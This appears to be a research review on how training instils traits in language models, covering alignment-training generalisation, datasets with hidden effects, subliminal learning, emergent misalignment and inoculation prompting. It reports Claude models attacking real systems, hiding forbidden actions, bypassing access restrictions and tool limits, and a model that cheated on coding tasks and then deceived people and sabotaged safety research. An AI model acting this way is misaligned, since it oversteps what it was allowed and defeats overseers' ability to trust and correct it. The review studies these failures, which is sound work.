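Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, gave a less hopeful assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote that the team was changing direction partly because of the need to understand misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

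The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on refusals, and Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, had the same problem. They warn that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning and probably wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it. Their tests cover a limited set of failures, mostly in small and medium-sized models, and other companies with different training systems might get different results.

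They disagree about what to expect from the better methods. Kutasov and colleagues are encouraged that documents and advice improved behaviour in situations very different from the training data, and they expect more data to improve it further. Anthropic had applied these methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, yet later models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were involved in the cybersecurity incidents of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also attributes one in January to an early version of Opus 4.6.

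Less serious cases support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. These were ordinary tasks with an obstacle, whereas the advice data and the blackmail tests both present an obvious ethical dilemma. A model could learn to reason well about such dilemmas and still fail to notice that a shortcut raises an ethical question.

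These incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe as the four it had disclosed. But few of those transcripts would have given Claude a real opportunity to do harm, so the search provides little evidence of how it behaves when it has one. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in most runs of a simulated version of its own incident.

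The incidents also don't show that training on the constitution failed to help. The same models might have behaved worse without it, and Anthropic's controlled experiments give good reason to think that in some situations they would have. But Lindsey's caution seems the better guide to how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a similar concern among its limitations, that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from Anthropic's previous rating of "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

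## Traits learned from examples that never describe them

Training can give a model a trait that no text has described to it. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset about business skills, and later found that this data had made the deployed model more dishonest. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite this case and argue that many other datasets could have equally unexpected effects. But nearly all the traits in these studies are easy to name, even though the training examples never mention them, so the research provides much less evidence about traits that would be hard to describe.

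### Ordinary-looking data with hidden effects

Ye and colleagues chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They then searched for datasets that brought out one of these behaviours, looked like ordinary training data and gave a reader little reason to expect the effect.

In one of their four methods, a language model writes a short specification for a dataset, with details such as its topic and requirements for the answers. It then writes about 150 questions and answers to fit. The researchers train a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on this data and test it for the target behaviour. They keep the most successful specifications, have the language model alter them slightly, and repeat the process.

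The four methods produced 6,575 datasets that raised the target behaviour above its normal rate. One contains everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Most of the datasets (72%) had the same effect on all five other models that the researchers tried, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, 53% had the same effect on all five.

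The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and guess which of the eight behaviours each would produce. They analysed the answers of the 21 who passed an attention check. Many datasets produced several of the behaviours, so the table gives two ways of scoring a guess.

| Who guessed | Named any behaviour the data produced | Named the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
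| Random choice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in the first column is partly luck. When it missed the target, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to produce. Its lead in the second column is harder to dismiss.

The effects were often small, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. The search selected for surprising datasets, so we can't use it to estimate how common such effects are in ordinary training data. But the results show that a careful reader can approve a dataset without noticing what a model will learn from it.

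### A trait passed on through numbers

Two of the four methods grew out of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
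4. A student model trains on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers "cat" far more often than before.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It was strongest when they trained a small set of weights, of the right size, added to the student, and it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. It also depended so much on the prompt that, judged by breadth, the disposition was very weak. After training under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, one student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about animals under the same prompt. The rate was 13% with no system prompt and 1% when the prompt called it Qwen, compared with 9% before training.

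The student never reads a description of the trait, but the process starts with one in the teacher's system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction that this prompt sets in the teacher's internal state. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) disputes this account, because steering vectors trained directly on a prompted teacher's numbers failed to pass on the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found a partial match, with students moving an average of 26% of the way along the direction produced by their teacher's prompt.

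### Examples that produce a description

Models can also learn to describe a trait they have only practised. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 500 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take $50 or a 50% chance of $100. The training answer was always the riskier option, and the questions did not include words such as "risk" and "safe".

When the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A copy trained on the same questions with the answers reversed said "cautious" every time. In another, less direct test, the researchers told the model that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked about photosynthesis, so the model had to use its own attitude to risk to choose a language.

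This is the reverse of the Pangolin experiment. A model can evidently go from examples to words as well as from words to behaviour.

However, some of this apparent self-knowledge was less specific to the model. The risk-seeking model also tended to say that the user's friend Lucy liked risk. Betley and colleagues then added questions about six other people, with ordinary answers, to the training data. After this, the model almost entirely stopped attributing the trait to other people, including those not mentioned in the new questions, but still described itself as risk-seeking. A developer who relies on a model's self-description may therefore need training data that distinguishes the model from others.

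The experiment doesn't show that the model needed the concept of risk to learn the behaviour. It might have first learned to pick long shots, then become able to name the habit as a by-product. Training a model on a preference with no convenient name would test this better.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, models trained on insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained none of these things.

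The persona selection model explains this as a change of character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identified a few directions in the model's internal state that already represented personas before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a copy that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned.

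Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that similarity to the training data explains the results better. They ran the original model on each test question x, recorded its internal state h(x), and compared this with the average state h̄ on the training questions:

d(x) = 1 − cos( h(x), h̄ )

The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction, so a larger d means the question is less like the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions with a larger d got less harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. The rate of misalignment also fell by about half on average when the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice.

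By contrast, when a system prompt told the original model to be evil, distance had no consistent relationship with harmfulness. The correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a matter of the model adopting a general evil persona.

This counts against a single evil character that is active everywhere. It counts less against the persona selection model, which allows the mixture of characters to change with the prompt. A question that resembles the training data could make the bad character more likely. The two accounts differ mainly in what they let a developer predict, and a developer can measure distance before training.

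The phenomenon is also sensitive to details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but most of that effect depended on differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models that misbehave at similar overall rates can do so in quite different ways.

### One line that changes the lesson

Inoculation prompting uses a description to limit what a model learns from bad examples. For example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English without that prompt, though it often still used capitals.

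The proposed explanation is that the prompt already leads the model to expect Spanish, so training has less to change. When a model assigns probability p to the correct next token, training pushes up that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish first word has a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. The prompt then reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them.

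The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code and on examples of cheating. It also worked on a dataset that had caused some misalignment even though the assistant in it merely had unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

A prompt saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the error did not. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, uses a simple mathematical model to derive the general rule that the best prompt is one that, before training, brings out as much of the unwanted behaviour and as little of the wanted behaviour as possible.

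Inoculation therefore depends on words that produce the behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching prompt about Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect, which the explanation doesn't account for.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning in November 2025. Their model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, then begun to deceive people and sabotage safety research. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a line permitting the cheating did not stop it, but reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that prompts strictly forbidding cheating made the misalignment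 worse.

The persona selection model may explain this. A well-behaved character might cheat when the prompt allows it, so permitted cheating is much weaker evidence of bad character than cheating against an explicit ban. One line beside each example also seems to have worked where documents presenting cheating as harmless failed in *Shallow Beliefs*, although the two studies used different models and training methods.

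### Misalignment that waits for a cue

The main objection to inoculation is that it may hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models looked safe on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the one used in training.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 3,000 harmless examples mixed with 90 whose answers fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 examples shared a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared without the prompt, but with it they called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

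Other prompts could also bring the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs. Models inoculated against insecure code behaved badly under prompts as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". A developer would struggle to list all such prompts in advance.

This problem also occurs without inoculation. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When they used a system prompt to request answers in the form of Python code, the rate was 22.3%.

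They suggest several reasons why Anthropic got better results. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which the inoculation prompt has already made likely. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 trained on its own inoculated answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time when given the prompt again, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Anthropic's model also reasoned in writing. In a test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither change removed the problem. The tests used small-scale supervised training, so the size of the risk in a commercial model is uncertain.

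### Attempts to contain the behaviour

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose adding a few examples without the unwanted behaviour. In their tests, 5% of the examples showed only the wanted behaviour. The researchers repeated these examples to fill a quarter of the training, and paired them with many different prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

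This reduced the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts in all six set-ups, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour than with ordinary inoculation. Examples wrongly labelled as clean brought much of the problem back, and the models still misbehaved when a prompt asked them to. The result suggests that a one-line prompt specifies the limits of a behaviour only roughly, and that demonstrations can specify them more precisely.

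Another approach replaces the ordinary words with an invented one, in the hope that nothing in normal use will resemble it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that some ordinary words still increased misalignment. The misalignment score was 0.21 by default, 0.51 when a prompt used "quarantine", and 0.43 when it used "simulation". The model had evidently linked the invented word to familiar words with similar meanings.

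Some behaviours are hard to inoculate against because no prompt brings them out. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) includes three set-ups of this kind. In other set-ups, prompts asking for harmful advice often failed too, possibly because the original model refused. A prompt can therefore fail because of earlier safety training as well as the limits of language.

### Personality from essays

The traits discussed so far take a few words to name. A whole human personality is harder to summarise, and Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to teach it through examples in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*. They used 2,467 essays, averaging about 770 words, by people with known Big Five profiles. Each profile marks a person as high or low on each of the five traits, which gives 32 possible profiles. The essays weren't written to display the traits.

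Fine-tuning reduced the variation in the models' answers to a personality questionnaire by about 15 to 33%, depending on the model. But the answers rarely matched the intended profile on all five traits. The best fine-tuned models matched 2 of the 32 profiles, while random guessing would match one on average. The best score overall was 3 of 32, from a model without fine-tuning. Random guessing would match three or more about 8% of the time.

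Steadier answers therefore don't prove that a model has acquired the right personality. Rajput and colleagues conclude that the essays contain too few cues, and they recommend using data about how people act in specific situations.

The study can't establish that models struggle to learn what nobody has put into words, though its results look like evidence for this. The questionnaire prompts printed in the paper also told the model which traits to adopt, so written descriptions failed along with the examples. The models were small or old, and each configuration had only one training run. A personality may also be hard to infer from one essay for reasons unrelated to language.

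### Predicting how far a trait spreads

When examples do instil a trait, its spread can be fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and tested them in others. The rates in the two fields followed an approximate line:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

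Here p_trained is the share of answers that show the trait in the training field, and p_new is the share in another field. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the normal (bell) curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope β measures how strongly the two rates move together.

Suppose α is −1, a value invented for this example, and a model gives unsafe answers to 97.7% of medical questions. With a slope of 0.63, the formula gives −1 + 0.63 × 2 = 0.26, or unsafe answers to about 60% of questions about home repairs. With a slope of 0.37, it gives −0.26, or about 40%. Mukherjee and colleagues measured these slopes for the two fields when they trained only the first three layers of the models or only the last three.

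When changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the trait's spread to new fields, it mostly did so by weakening the trait in the training field too. Training only the later layers meant that a given increase in unsafe answers in the training field came with a smaller increase in new fields. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the trait was about as common in new fields as in the training field.

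The researchers also used lines fitted on four models to predict results for the fifth. The predictions typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe answers. The method is useful to a developer who has already trained a model and measured the trait in one field. It doesn't predict which trait will appear from the training data alone, which machine-learning researchers tried and failed to do in the study by Ye and colleagues.

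"Unsafe" and "sycophantic" are both easy traits to describe, but models generalise them differently. How widely a model applies what it has learned must therefore depend on more than how easy the trait is to describe.

### Does ease of description matter in itself?

People usually write more about behaviours that are easy to describe, so a model has seen more of them in pretraining. These behaviours are also often simpler. To show that ease of description itself helps a model learn, an experiment would have to vary it while holding pretraining exposure and simplicity constant. No published study appears to have done this.

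Lovering and colleagues came close to isolating ease of description in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, but they compared features by how easy they were to extract, not by whether they had names. Rytting and Wingate's gibberish task can't isolate it either, because it changed how familiar the words were.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes teaching models new words for concepts and asking the models to explain those words. This suggests that researchers can choose which concepts to name.

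The missing experiment could use invented pottery. Each pot has several visible marks, and two rules of equal complexity, A and B, sort the pots into groups. The researchers would then proceed as follows:

1. They write documents that show pots sorted by both rules. For rule A, every document uses the same invented word for the preferred group, such as "velsh". For rule B, each document uses a different invented word.
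2. They train one copy of a model on these documents. A second copy trains on the same documents with the naming reversed, so that rule B has the stable word.
3. They check that the naming worked by finding the shortest prompt that makes each copy follow each rule 90% of the time.
4. They train separate versions of both copies on conversations in which the assistant recommends pots by one of the rules, without using any of the invented words.
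5. They count the conversations needed to reach 90% accuracy on new pots, then test whether the preference extends to tiles with the same marks and survives further training.

Both rules would be absent from pretraining, and the documents would show each equally often. Reversing the names would cancel out any remaining difference in difficulty. If models learned the named rule from fewer conversations, the name would be the likely cause. If they learned both equally fast, familiarity or simplicity would better explain the advantage of describable behaviours.

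With natural behaviours, the researchers would have to measure difficulty instead. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that compares how many bits are needed to encode each training answer using the model's predictions while it is still learning with how many are needed once training has finished. The researchers should match difficulty on a model that has had little training on language, because matching it on the pretrained model would remove the advantage they were trying to detect.

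A positive result could have two explanations. The model might now be able to describe the rule, or repeated use of the stable word might have made the rule easier to extract from the model's internal state. Testing both copies with a probe before the conversations would show whether the named rule was already easier to extract. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several invented words, since a model might already associate "velsh" with something.
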